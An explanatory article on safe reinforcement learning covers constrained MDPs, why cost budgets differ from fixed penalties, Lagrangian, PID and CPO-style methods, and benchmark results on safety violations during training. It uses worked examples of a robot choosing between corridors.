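# Safe reinforcement learning and safety before adaptation to a new task

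## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to be safe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program that controls a robot or plays a game, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts learns to favour behaviour that scores well. The method has produced programs that play Go at a superhuman level and controllers for complex robots. But the agent has to make mistakes to learn from them, and those mistakes can cause harm. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn this way while keeping harm within stated limits.

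*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning policies that maximise expected reward in problems where it also matters to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", during learning, deployment or both. This definition doesn't specify how much harm is acceptable, how to measure it, or when the limit applies. Researchers have answered these questions differently, and an agent that is safe under one answer can be unsafe under another.

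The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, which for a robot might be its position and speed. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the environment moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. One run from a starting state to an end point is an episode. The rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state is its policy, written $\pi$. A policy may be random, in which case $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

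$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma \, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 \, r(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the total. García and Fernández call this criterion risk-neutral because it depends only on the average total. A policy that earns 100 in every episode scores the same as one that earns 200 half the time and nothing the other half.

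Harm enters as a second signal. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c(s, a)$, which counts harm separately from reward, and a cost budget $d$, the most of it that the designer allows:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c(s_0, a_0) + \gamma \, c(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 \, c(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\right] \le d$$

Each kind of harm has its own cost and budget, and a policy that meets all the constraints is called feasible. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and call it the prevalent formalism of recent years. The costs are often crude. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, some costs equal 1 at any step where the agent exceeds a speed limit, leaves the permitted region or touches the ground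 with a restricted limb. Others increase gradually, for instance with the agent's height above a threshold. The budget can be adjusted to make the same environment lenient or strict.

The formula applies, for example, to a robot that has to cross a building by one of two corridors. The short route gives a reward of 10, whether or not the robot crashes, and the robot crashes there with probability 0.2. The long route gives a reward of 6, and the robot never crashes there. Each crash has a cost of 1, and the budget is an average of 0.05 crashes per episode. If the robot takes the short route with probability $p$, it gets an average reward of $6 + 4p$ and crashes $0.2p$ times per episode on average, so $p$ can be at most 0.25. The best policy within the budget takes the short route a quarter of the time and gets an average reward of 7.

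That policy solves the CMDP exactly, but it crashes in one episode out of twenty and will keep doing so for as long as the robot runs, even though it has finished learning and the optimisation worked correctly. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), which covers uses such as the control of chemical plants, likewise notes that the CMDP formulation provides only statistical guarantees of safety.

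The best policy in the corridor is also random. Kushwaha and colleagues connect random policies with problems that have several constraints, where a mixture of actions may be the only way to meet all the bounds exactly, but the corridor needs a random policy with only one constraint. A robot that always takes the short route crashes four times as often as the budget allows, and one that always takes the long route earns 6 when it could earn 7 by choosing randomly between the two.

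### Why a budget differs from a penalty

In the corridor, subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward never singles out the right policy, though it would be simpler than keeping a second signal. The agent would maximise $r - \lambda c$ for some fixed weight $\lambda$, making the short route worth $10 - 0.2\lambda$ and the long route 6, which are equal at $\lambda = 20$. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the robot always takes the short route and crashes in a fifth of its episodes, and if it is larger, the robot always takes the long route and gives up reward that the budget would have allowed. At $\lambda = 20$, every mixture of the two routes scores 6, so the objective does not favour taking the short route a quarter of the time over taking it half the time or always.

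The same problem arises outside corridors. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions that it monitors, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. It can do this by choosing at random, with equal probability, between the two moves available at each step. But no fixed set of rewards for being in each place will reliably produce that behaviour. If one region gives more reward than the other, the best policy ignores the region that gives less. If the regions give the same reward as each other but less than the base, the agent spends half its time at the base, which is too much; if they give more than the base, it stays in one region. If all three places give the same reward, every policy does equally well.

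Sometimes no fixed penalty weight makes the wanted policy even tie for best. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties across deep learning, shows that in non-convex problems a fixed weight can reach only part of the trade-off curve between the objective and the constraint. In the corridor example, suppose the robot must always use the same route, and a third route gives a reward of 6.5 with a crash probability of 0.05. This third route is now the best feasible choice. But it beats the long route only if $\lambda$ is below 10 and the short route only if $\lambda$ is above 23, so no single value of $\lambda$ makes the robot choose it.

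Fixed penalties also have practical problems. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer cannot tell before training what level of safety a given penalty will produce. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may fail to learn anything. They add that even a fixed penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not account for harm during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a fixed fine and a high enough fare, reckless driving can be profitable. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. (In constrained optimisation, this adjustable fine is called a Lagrange multiplier.)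 The collision rate is also easier to choose than the fine, because people who run a fleet of cars can usually say what rate they would tolerate, but hardly anyone can say how many fares a collision is worth.

A designer who sets a budget must still choose the threshold and write the cost function. García and Fernández list the choice of threshold as a drawback of constrained methods, since a bad one is either too permissive or too restrictive. Ray and colleagues respond to the complaint that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. They conjecture that a cost should carry over between tasks better than a reward does. For example, a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling a different one, while a cost for striking a human being applies to both. That seems right about the cost function, but a policy that keeps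 this cost low in one task may not keep it low in another.

### What the constraint limits

Surveys classify the meanings of "safe" in different ways. García and Fernández divide the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. In the first group they distinguish worst-case, risk-sensitive and constrained criteria, plus others borrowed from finance. Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cover methods, theory and applications more broadly. By 2024 there was enough work on the constrained criterion alone to classify it separately, and Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common versions. These differ largely in what the constraint limits.

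Expected cumulative cost, the quantity in the CMDP formula above, is among the most popular choices. Wachi and colleagues attribute this to convenience, because cost has the same mathematical form as reward and the same methods can estimate and improve both. The weakness is that an average doesn't show how cost varies between episodes. A policy with a cost of 1 in every episode has the same expected cost as a policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. Discounting can also make late failures count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash with a cost of 1 adds only about 0.13 to the total if it happens at step 200, although it is as serious as a crash at the start.

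A designer who cares about whether something happens at all, more than about how often, can put the limit on the probability of violation:

$$\Pr_\pi\left[\text{the agent enters an unsafe state at some step}\right] \le \delta$$

Spacecraft landing is a typical use, with $\delta$ as the accepted chance of a crash. Limiting the probability of a violation differs from limiting expected cost when harm can recur within an episode. A robot that gets stuck in a hazard zone for 50 steps in one episode out of a hundred has an expected count of 0.5 unsafe steps but a violation probability of only 0.01. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so, as Wachi and colleagues show, a limit on the undiscounted expected number is a conservative substitute for a limit on the probability. In the corridor, the two quantities are equal because the robot can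 crash only once per episode.

Tail risk is the severity of the worst episodes. It is commonly measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. Under the policy that solves the CMDP, the corridor robot crashes in one episode in twenty, so half of its worst tenth of episodes are crashes and the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0.5. To lower this to 0.05, the robot may take the short route only once in forty episodes, and it then earns 6.1 instead of 7. Kushwaha and colleagues note that constraints of this kind often do not fit the linear structure of a CMDP and require specialised algorithms. Older work measured risk by the variance of the return, which is easier to write down but a poor match for harm. García and Fernández object that variance penalises unexpectedly high returns as well as low ones and can understate rare, severe events.

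The worst-case criterion ignores probabilities and judges a policy by the worst outcome it can produce. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Matthias Heger in which, leaving aside a term common to both, one policy returns 311 on average and 44 at worst, while another returns 310 both on average and at worst. A risk-neutral agent chooses the first policy because its average is one point higher, while a worst-case agent chooses the second, as most people would. The criterion is less attractive when every useful action carries a small chance of disaster. Chris Gaskett tested a worst-case learner on a simulated cliff walk with random disturbances and found it so pessimistic that its caution could do more harm than good. A second version of the criterion guards against ignorance of how the environment behaves, rather than against chance. The designer specifies a set of possible transition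 models, and the agent maximises its expected return under the least favourable one.

The strictest common requirement is the state-wise constraint, a condition that must hold at every step and in every episode:

$$\Pr_\pi\left[c(s_t, a_t) \le \xi\right] = 1 \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Kushwaha and colleagues give examples of limits that must not be broken even once, such as those on the torque on a robot's joint, the dose of a drug, or the pressure in a reactor vessel. In the corridor, a state-wise constraint against crashing rules out the short route. The robot takes the long route every time and earns 6, which is 1 less per episode than it earns with the budget of 0.05. Wachi and colleagues describe this tradeoff more generally, noting that requirements that must hold with probability 1 usually bring more safety and less reward.

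Wachi and colleagues show that there is fairly little difference between a safety limit on a total and a limit on each step. Suppose a robot must never accumulate more than 10 units of wear in an episode. It can track how much of the 10 units remains and, at every step, refuse any action whose wear would exceed that amount. This turns the limit on the total into a limit on each step, with a threshold that changes over time. However, this method cannot turn a guarantee about the average episode into one about every episode.

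The two kinds of guarantee coincide in one case, when the allowed expected cost is zero. Cost is never negative in these problems, so an expected cost of zero means that harm has probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) therefore sets the cost threshold to 0 for all the algorithms it compares, aiming for safety with probability 1. In the corridor, a budget of 0 likewise leaves only the long route. Setting the threshold to zero does not ensure that a learning algorithm will reach it.

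Under one definition outside this scheme, an agent is safe if it can always return to where it started, so that every mistake is reversible. Ray and colleagues accept this as a rule of thumb in some robotics problems but reject it as a general definition, because it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

### When the limit applies

So far the robot in the corridor has known its crash probabilities, but a learning agent has to discover them. Suppose it spends 1,000 episodes learning and takes the short route in 500 of them. It will crash about 100 times, twice what a budget of 0.05 per episode would allow, and may still finish with a feasible policy. For this reason, Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the average cost over all of training as well as the cost of the final policy. Wachi and colleagues record in their survey whether each algorithm guarantees safety during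 training, after convergence, or both. They find that methods for cumulative constraints are usually designed for safety after convergence, while methods for state-wise constraints are typically designed for safety during training as well.

Two periods are enough for an agent that learns one problem and stays with it, but many agents are meant to work on more than one. A task is a single decision problem with its own transition probabilities, rewards and costs. A task distribution is a probability distribution over tasks. For example, a delivery robot may work in many buildings, each with different floors and loads. Adaptation is the change in the agent's behaviour as it gathers data on a new task, whether or not its parameters change. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on many tasks so that it adapts quickly.

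Adaptation matters when tasks differ in something that the agent cannot observe directly and can learn only by acting, such as how slippery a floor is. Variation between tasks does not by itself make adaptation necessary. In the Safety Gym environments, for example, the obstacles change position every episode, but the robot can sense them, so one fixed policy can respond to each layout.

A designer can require such an agent to be safe at four times. The first is during the original training, when the requirement may be weak or absent because most training takes place in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody. The second is when the agent first meets a new task and has to act before it has any data about it. The policy it follows at that moment is its prior policy, and the safety of this policy is called pre-adaptation safety. The third is during adaptation, when the agent tries one policy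 after another. If every policy it tries is feasible, this is safe exploration. The fourth is after adaptation, when the agent knows its task well, like the robot with known corridors.

Safety at one of these times does not imply safety at another. An agent can have no safety violations in training, crash in its first episode on an unfamiliar floor, and be feasible from the tenth episode onwards. An evaluation that starts after adaptation would exclude the crash and give the agent a perfect safety score.

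When an agent first encounters a new task, it has not yet learned anything from that task. García and Fernández argue that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot avoid every undesirable situation without some knowledge from outside its own interaction with that environment, because otherwise it must visit a bad state to learn that the state is bad. For a prior policy, which the agent follows before adapting, this knowledge has to come from the designer or from earlier tasks. The designer also has to decide whether the safety budget limits the expected cost in each task or the average across tasks. If the prior policy has an expected cost of zero in nine tasks out of ten and 0.5 in the remaining one, the average is 0.05. The agent then meets a budget of 0.05 on average but exceeds it tenfold in the one harmful task.

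## How does constrained policy optimisation keep cost within a budget?

In the corridor, no fixed penalty on crashes singles out the policy that takes the short route a quarter of the time. Lagrangian methods therefore let the penalty change during training. They put the reward, the cost and the budget into one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

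A policy's objective value falls by the multiplier $\lambda$ for each unit of expected cost above the budget and rises by $\lambda$ for each unit below it.

To see how a price can stand in for a constraint, imagine an opponent who looks at the agent's policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can raise $\lambda$ without limit and push $\mathcal{L}$ towards minus infinity. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves the plain reward $J(\pi)$. The best choice against this opponent is the best feasible policy, so the constrained problem is the same as

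$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda)$$

Training algorithms work in the opposite order. They find the best policy for a given $\lambda$, and then look for the $\lambda$ that makes the result smallest:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} D(\lambda), \qquad D(\lambda) = \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda)$$

This order is practical because $\lambda d$ is constant when $\lambda$ is fixed, so finding $D(\lambda)$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. The remaining search is over one number per constraint. The function $D$ is also convex, or bowl-shaped, so small steps downhill lead to its minimum.

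But changing the order can change the answer. $D(\lambda)$ is never lower than the reward of the best feasible policy, because that policy pays nothing at any price. The amount by which the minimum of $D$ exceeds this reward is the duality gap. In the corridor, a robot that takes the short route with probability $p$ has

$$\mathcal{L} = 6 + 4p - \lambda\,(0.2p - 0.05)$$

Below $\lambda = 20$ the robot does best with $p = 1$, so $D(\lambda) = 10 - 0.15\lambda$. Above 20 it does best with $p = 0$, so $D(\lambda) = 6 + 0.05\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda = 20$, where $D$ reaches its minimum of 7. The best reward within the budget is also 7, so the gap is zero.

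There is no gap between the best feasible reward and the minimum of $D$ when the robot may choose its route at random. In the earlier example with a third route, if the robot must always use the same route, the best feasible reward is 6.5, but the minimum of $D$ is still 7.

### What a zero duality gap gives a practitioner

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero in any CMDP where rewards and costs are bounded, the agent is free to use any random policy, and at least one policy stays strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). The proof describes each policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can be produced by a single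 policy. The curve relating the budget to the best achievable reward is therefore concave, with no dents that a penalty weight could miss.

The corridor meets Slater's condition because the long route has a cost of 0, below the budget of 0.05. A budget of zero, which designers use when they want no harm at all, fails the condition because no policy can have a negative cost. The theorem's guarantee then doesn't apply, although a particular problem may still be solvable. If no policy is feasible, the multiplier grows without limit. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a motion-planning method for self-driving cars, uses this by learning a separate multiplier for each state and treating a state as unsafe when its multiplier passes a high threshold.

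The search for the right multiplier follows a simple rule. The algorithm trains a policy for the present $\lambda_k$, measures its cost and adjusts the price with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_{k+1}) - d)\bigr)$$

With a step size of 20, the multiplier in the corridor rises by $20 \times (0.2 - 0.05) = 3$ after an iteration on the short route and falls by $20 \times 0.05 = 1$ after an iteration on the long one. If the multiplier starts at zero, the robot takes the short route for seven iterations, which raises the multiplier to 21. The robot then takes the long route and the multiplier falls to 20, where the routes tie. If the robot takes the short route whenever they tie, the multiplier rises to 23, falls to 22, 21 and 20 over the next three iterations, and the cycle repeats. The robot therefore takes the short route in one iteration out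 of four, and averages 0.05 crashes and a reward of 7 per episode over the cycle.

However, no single iteration follows the policy the designer wanted. If an engineer stops training, the robot always takes the same route, and so either exceeds the budget or gives up reward. The start of training is worse, because if each iteration has 1,000 episodes, the robot crashes about 1,400 times in the first seven iterations, while the budget would allow 350.

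Paternain and colleagues also bound how many iterations this procedure needs. For the corridor, with the step size of 20 and a tolerance of 1, their formula gives at most 10. But the bound applies to the value of $D$, which can be nearly right while the policy is badly wrong. At $\lambda = 19$, $D$ is 7.15, close to the correct 7, but the best policy for that $\lambda$ crashes four times as often as the budget allows. Even knowing the correct $\lambda$ is not enough to recover the correct policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make a related point about their agent that monitors two regions. No fixed rewards produce the right behaviour there, and they rule out a lack of convexity as the explanation, because that problem has no duality gap either.

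The theorem is weaker for neural networks, which cannot represent every policy. Suppose a network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state to within a total error of $\epsilon$. Paternain and colleagues show that the minimum of $D$ then falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$\bigl(B_0 + \lambda B\bigr)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and the cost at a single step, and $\lambda$ is the right multiplier for a slightly stricter budget. With both bounds at 1, $\lambda = 20$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the shortfall could be 21, in a problem where the total reward cannot exceed 100. And as they acknowledge, most networks in use do not come close to representing every policy, because they output only the mean of an action distribution, and sometimes its variance. A robot that steers with one average angle plus some noise cannot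 turn left a quarter of the time and right otherwise. It will sometimes drive at the wall between the corridors.

The convergence result also assumes that, for every multiplier, the learning algorithm finds a policy within a fixed error of the best one. Paternain and colleagues tested this assumption in a grid world much like the corridor, where an agent must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal and avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the best policy exactly for each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single step of policy improvement per multiplier, the gap shrank more slowly and only came close to zero. When they forced the agent to treat each large block of the grid as one state, the gap grew, and with the largest blocks the agent learned no successful policy.

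The result justifies searching for a Lagrange multiplier instead of handling the constraint directly, and it explains why doing so need not sacrifice reward. It doesn't guarantee that the policies found during the search, including the final one, keep cost within the budget.

### Damping the multiplier

In practice, training updates the policy and the multiplier together, without first finding the best policy for each multiplier value, so the policy lags behind the multiplier. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, and by the time the policy has become safe, the multiplier is too high. The agent becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls, and the cost rises above the budget again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed either these swings or an overshoot that settled slowly in most of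 the Safety Gym environments. They also note that earlier proofs of convergence require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which allows many unsafe iterations.

Engineers know this behaviour from thermostats and cruise control. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control, and integral control on its own tends to oscillate. Stooke and colleagues added the two other terms of the standard PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). With $\Delta_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ for the present violation and $I_k = \max(0, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$ for the running total, the multiplier is

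$$\lambda_k = \max\Bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D \max\bigl(0,\, J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_{k-1})\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The proportional term, with weight $K_P$, raises the penalty per unit of cost as soon as the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it as soon as the cost drops. The derivative term, with weight $K_D$, raises this penalty when the cost is increasing, even if it is still within the budget. The derivative term does not respond to decreases, so it never discourages the agent from becoming safer.

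In tests on Safety Gym, proportional control damped the swings for a four-legged robot with 12 joints at cost limits from 50 to 200. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed the swings, but it made the penalty jump between extremes and reduced the robot's reward. Proportional control kept the reward high over a wide range of $K_I$, and derivative control removed remaining overshoot.

The formula also shows that PID control cannot learn the right multiplier without some violations. Once the cost has settled at the budget, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, so the multiplier equals the integral term, which only violations can raise. For the multiplier to settle at 20 in the corridor, with $K_I = 20$ and a start at zero, the robot's excess crash rates must add up to at least 1 over the iterations of training. The plain method accumulates 1.05 in its first seven iterations. A better controller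 can spread the violations out or avoid later ones.

A multiplier learned in one task may not suit another. If the short route in a second building has a crash probability of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the routes tie at a multiplier of 40. A robot that keeps the multiplier of 20 from the first building always takes the short route and crashes twice as often as the budget allows, even though the second building is less dangerous. Stooke and colleagues address the simple case in which two tasks differ only in the scale of their rewards. They rescaled the cost gradient to match the reward gradient, and training then went almost identically when they multiplied or divided the rewards by 10. Other differences between tasks also matter. For a multiplier that the agent adjusts at deployment, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found workable upper limits from 1 to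 30 in five environments.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats both the PID rule and the ordinary rule as special cases of a more general controller, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The tests so far are all in simulation. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the slow multiplier and add a correction that acts only while the policy exceeds the budget. Its strength depends on how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters. If the cost is 10 above the budget and falls by 5 per unit of change in the parameters, the boundary is about 2 units away. If it falls by only 0.5 per unit, the boundary is about 20 units away and the policy needs a stronger correction. They report that CSPO gets back within the budget faster than earlier Lagrangian and penalty methods and achieves higher returns under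 the constraint. It still assumes Slater's condition, and it corrects a violation only after it occurs.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep every update within the budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented it as the first general method of this kind for neural network policies. CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch at each update instead of adjusting the old one.

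The difficulty is that the algorithm needs to know the cost of a new policy before anyone has run it. CPO estimates this cost from data on the current policy, $\pi_k$. The estimate relies on the cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$, which is the extra cost to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. For a new policy $\pi$,

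$$J_c(\pi) \approx J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr]$$

This average uses actions from the new policy but states from the old one, so the estimate is good only while both policies visit roughly the same states. For example, a robot that has always driven slowly has no data on what happens at high speed.

CPO limits how far the policy may move in one update, to stay where the estimate is good. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The new policy's average divergence from the old one must be at most $\delta$, and the policies that satisfy this limit form the trust region. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an earlier method without cost constraints, uses the same limit. CPO picks the policy with the highest estimated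 reward among those in the trust region whose estimated cost is within the budget.

Solving this exactly is impractical for a network with thousands of parameters, so CPO simplifies it once more. It replaces the reward and the cost by straight-line approximations and the divergence by a quadratic one. If $x$ is the change in the parameters, the problem becomes

$$\max_x \; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad h + b^\top x \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^\top H x \le \delta$$

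Here $g$ and $b$ are the directions in which reward and cost increase fastest, and $h = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ is the amount by which the current policy's cost exceeds the budget (negative if the cost is below it). The matrix $H$ measures how strongly each parameter change alters the policy's behaviour.

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.5$, so the trust region is a circle of radius 1. Reward increases equally with both parameters, so $g = (1, 1)$, and cost increases only with the first, so $b = (1, 0)$.

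- If the policy is 1.5 below the budget, no step in the circle can reach the limit. CPO ignores the cost and moves by $(0.71, 0.71)$.
- If it is 0.2 below the budget, the first parameter may increase by at most 0.2. The best step is $(0.2, 0.98)$.
- If it is 0.5 above the budget, the first parameter must fall by at least 0.5. The step $(-0.5, 0.87)$ returns the estimated cost to the limit and still improves the reward.
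- If it is 1.5 above the budget, no step in the circle is enough. CPO then takes a recovery step, $(-1, 0)$, which reduces the cost as fast as possible and disregards the reward.

After calculating a step, CPO checks whether the sampled estimates of cost and divergence are within their limits. If either is too high, CPO shortens the step and checks again.

Achiam and colleagues derive a bound on the violation after one update. If the algorithm solves the problem exactly as stated before the straight-line simplification, then

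$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest. The bound has the right shape, since smaller steps allow smaller violations, but it is very loose. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and with these values the last term is about 5,600 times $\epsilon_c$. If the new policy's actions add a cost of just 0.01 in the worst state, the bound permits a violation of 56, while the budgets in those experiments were between 0.1 and 10. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 200, so the bound says nothing once $\epsilon_c$ is above about 0.036. Achiam and colleagues also give a stricter update that does guarantee the constraint, but its steps are too small to be useful when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

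In practice, CPO relies on accurate estimates. The straight-line approximation can miss a sharp rise in cost, the data can be noisy, and the new policy can reach states that the old one did not visit. Achiam and colleagues found that one setting for estimating cost advantages made CPO greatly overestimate the cost gradient and take unsafe steps. In most experiments, they also added a safety margin by having CPO limit the cost plus the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps.

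The CPO experiments used simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe strip, or collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually ended within the budget but often exceeded it during training. In one run of the Lagrangian method, a four-legged robot stayed close to the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the budget but could greatly reduce its reward. Most of these comparisons measured the cost with the added safety margin, which is the quantity CPO was limiting. A separate test on the original cost found that CPO stayed close to the limit even without the margin.

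### Keeping away from the boundary

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) argues that CPO overshoots because its cost estimates are noisy and because the constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the limit. In the two-parameter example, the policy that is 1.5 below the budget moves towards the limit as though there were no constraint.

C-TRPO builds the cost into the trust region by adding a barrier term to the divergence. This term grows without limit as the new policy's cost approaches the budget. With a logarithmic barrier, one of the forms the paper considers, moving from a cost 10 below the budget to 5 below adds about 0.3 to the divergence, moving to 1 below adds 6.7, and moving to 0.1 below adds 94. Since the total divergence must stay small, the policy can change freely in directions that don't affect the cost but only slowly in directions that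 raise it. If the algorithm could solve the optimisation problem in each update exactly and started from a safe policy, it would never leave the safe set.

The practical version of C-TRPO has to estimate the new policy's cost, so it can still leave the safe set. When that happens, it reduces the cost as CPO does, but continues until the cost is below 80% of the budget, which stops the policy from hovering at the limit. This margin explains only part of the improvement, since C-TRPO without it had fewer violations in training than CPO with it. When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to the cost estimates, violations increased again. The barrier makes estimation errors less dangerous, but the method still needs good estimates. CPO's own formulation remains in use, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same local problem.

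Some penalty methods also keep their distance from the boundary, and they do so with a fixed weight. The penalty applies to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the budget, and is zero otherwise. In the corridor, the objective becomes

$$6 + 4p - \lambda \max(0,\; 0.2p - 0.05)$$

For any $\lambda$ above 20, this is largest at exactly $p = 0.25$, because crashes within the budget incur no penalty. Belouadah and colleagues object that such methods need careful tuning and often large weights. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a penalty of this kind and kept its policies within the budget for most of training, while Lagrangian methods converged less reliably and their cost swung above and below the limit.

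### Violations in training and in the final policy

Early comparisons gave conflicting results about which method works best. In the 2017 experiments, CPO enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method. Two years later, Ray and colleagues compared the two approaches on Safety Gym and, according to Stooke and colleagues, found that simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better. The PID method then improved on those results.

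A more recent comparison by Milosevic and colleagues helps explain the disagreement, because it separates the final policy's cost from the violations during training. They trained ten methods on eight tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium*, a newer benchmark introduced by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023). Four tasks reward a robot for travelling far and penalise high speed, and four reward it for reaching goals and penalise unsafe states. Each method trained for 10 million steps with each of five random seeds. To measure violations during training, they added up the excess over the budget at every iteration, so that a very safe iteration could not cancel an unsafe one. The table gives their results for six methods on one task of each type. P3O is a penalty method, and the PPO in two of the names stands for Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used learning algorithm that avoids large policy changes.

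| Method | Locomotion: reward | Final cost | Excess in training | Navigation: reward | Final cost | Excess in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with Lagrangian | 5,815 | 12.7 | 1,299 | 30.9 | 31.7 | 6,322 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 5,327 | 22.0 | 1,110 | 34.6 | 20.6 | 4,890 |
| PPO with PID Lagrangian | 5,877 | 20.3 | 914 | 8.1 | 33.3 | 2,574 |
| CPO | 5,570 | 16.2 | 117 | 29.8 | 23.1 | 2,247 |
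| C-TRPO | 5,513 | 12.2 | 186 | 30.3 | 21.7 | 1,466 |
| P3O | 5,492 | 4.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 1,368 |

In the locomotion task, PPO with a Lagrangian finished with a lower cost than CPO but had eleven times as much excess cost during training. Comparing only the final policies would therefore give the wrong ranking for a robot that learns on real hardware. In the navigation task, TRPO with a Lagrangian had the highest reward and the second-lowest final cost in the table, but more than three times the training violations of C-TRPO.

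P3O had the fewest violations in both tasks but got almost no reward in navigation. The PID controller also reduced violations in both tasks, but in navigation it lost most of the reward and still finished with the highest cost. Stooke and colleagues got a much better result with the controller on Safety Gym, using their own tuning. The differences between CPO and C-TRPO are less certain. CPO did slightly better in the locomotion task, but the two methods' ranges over five seeds overlap.

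Across all eight tasks, Milosevic and colleagues classify C-TRPO and TRPO with a Lagrangian as probably safe at the end of training, and CPO as probably unsafe. Methods that depend on Lagrangian updates tended to earn high rewards but accumulate many violations. C-TRPO had far fewer violations than the other methods with high rewards. Milosevic and colleagues developed C-TRPO, so independent tests would be stronger evidence, but even in their own results it exceeded the budget during training in both tasks in the table.

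### Language models and robots

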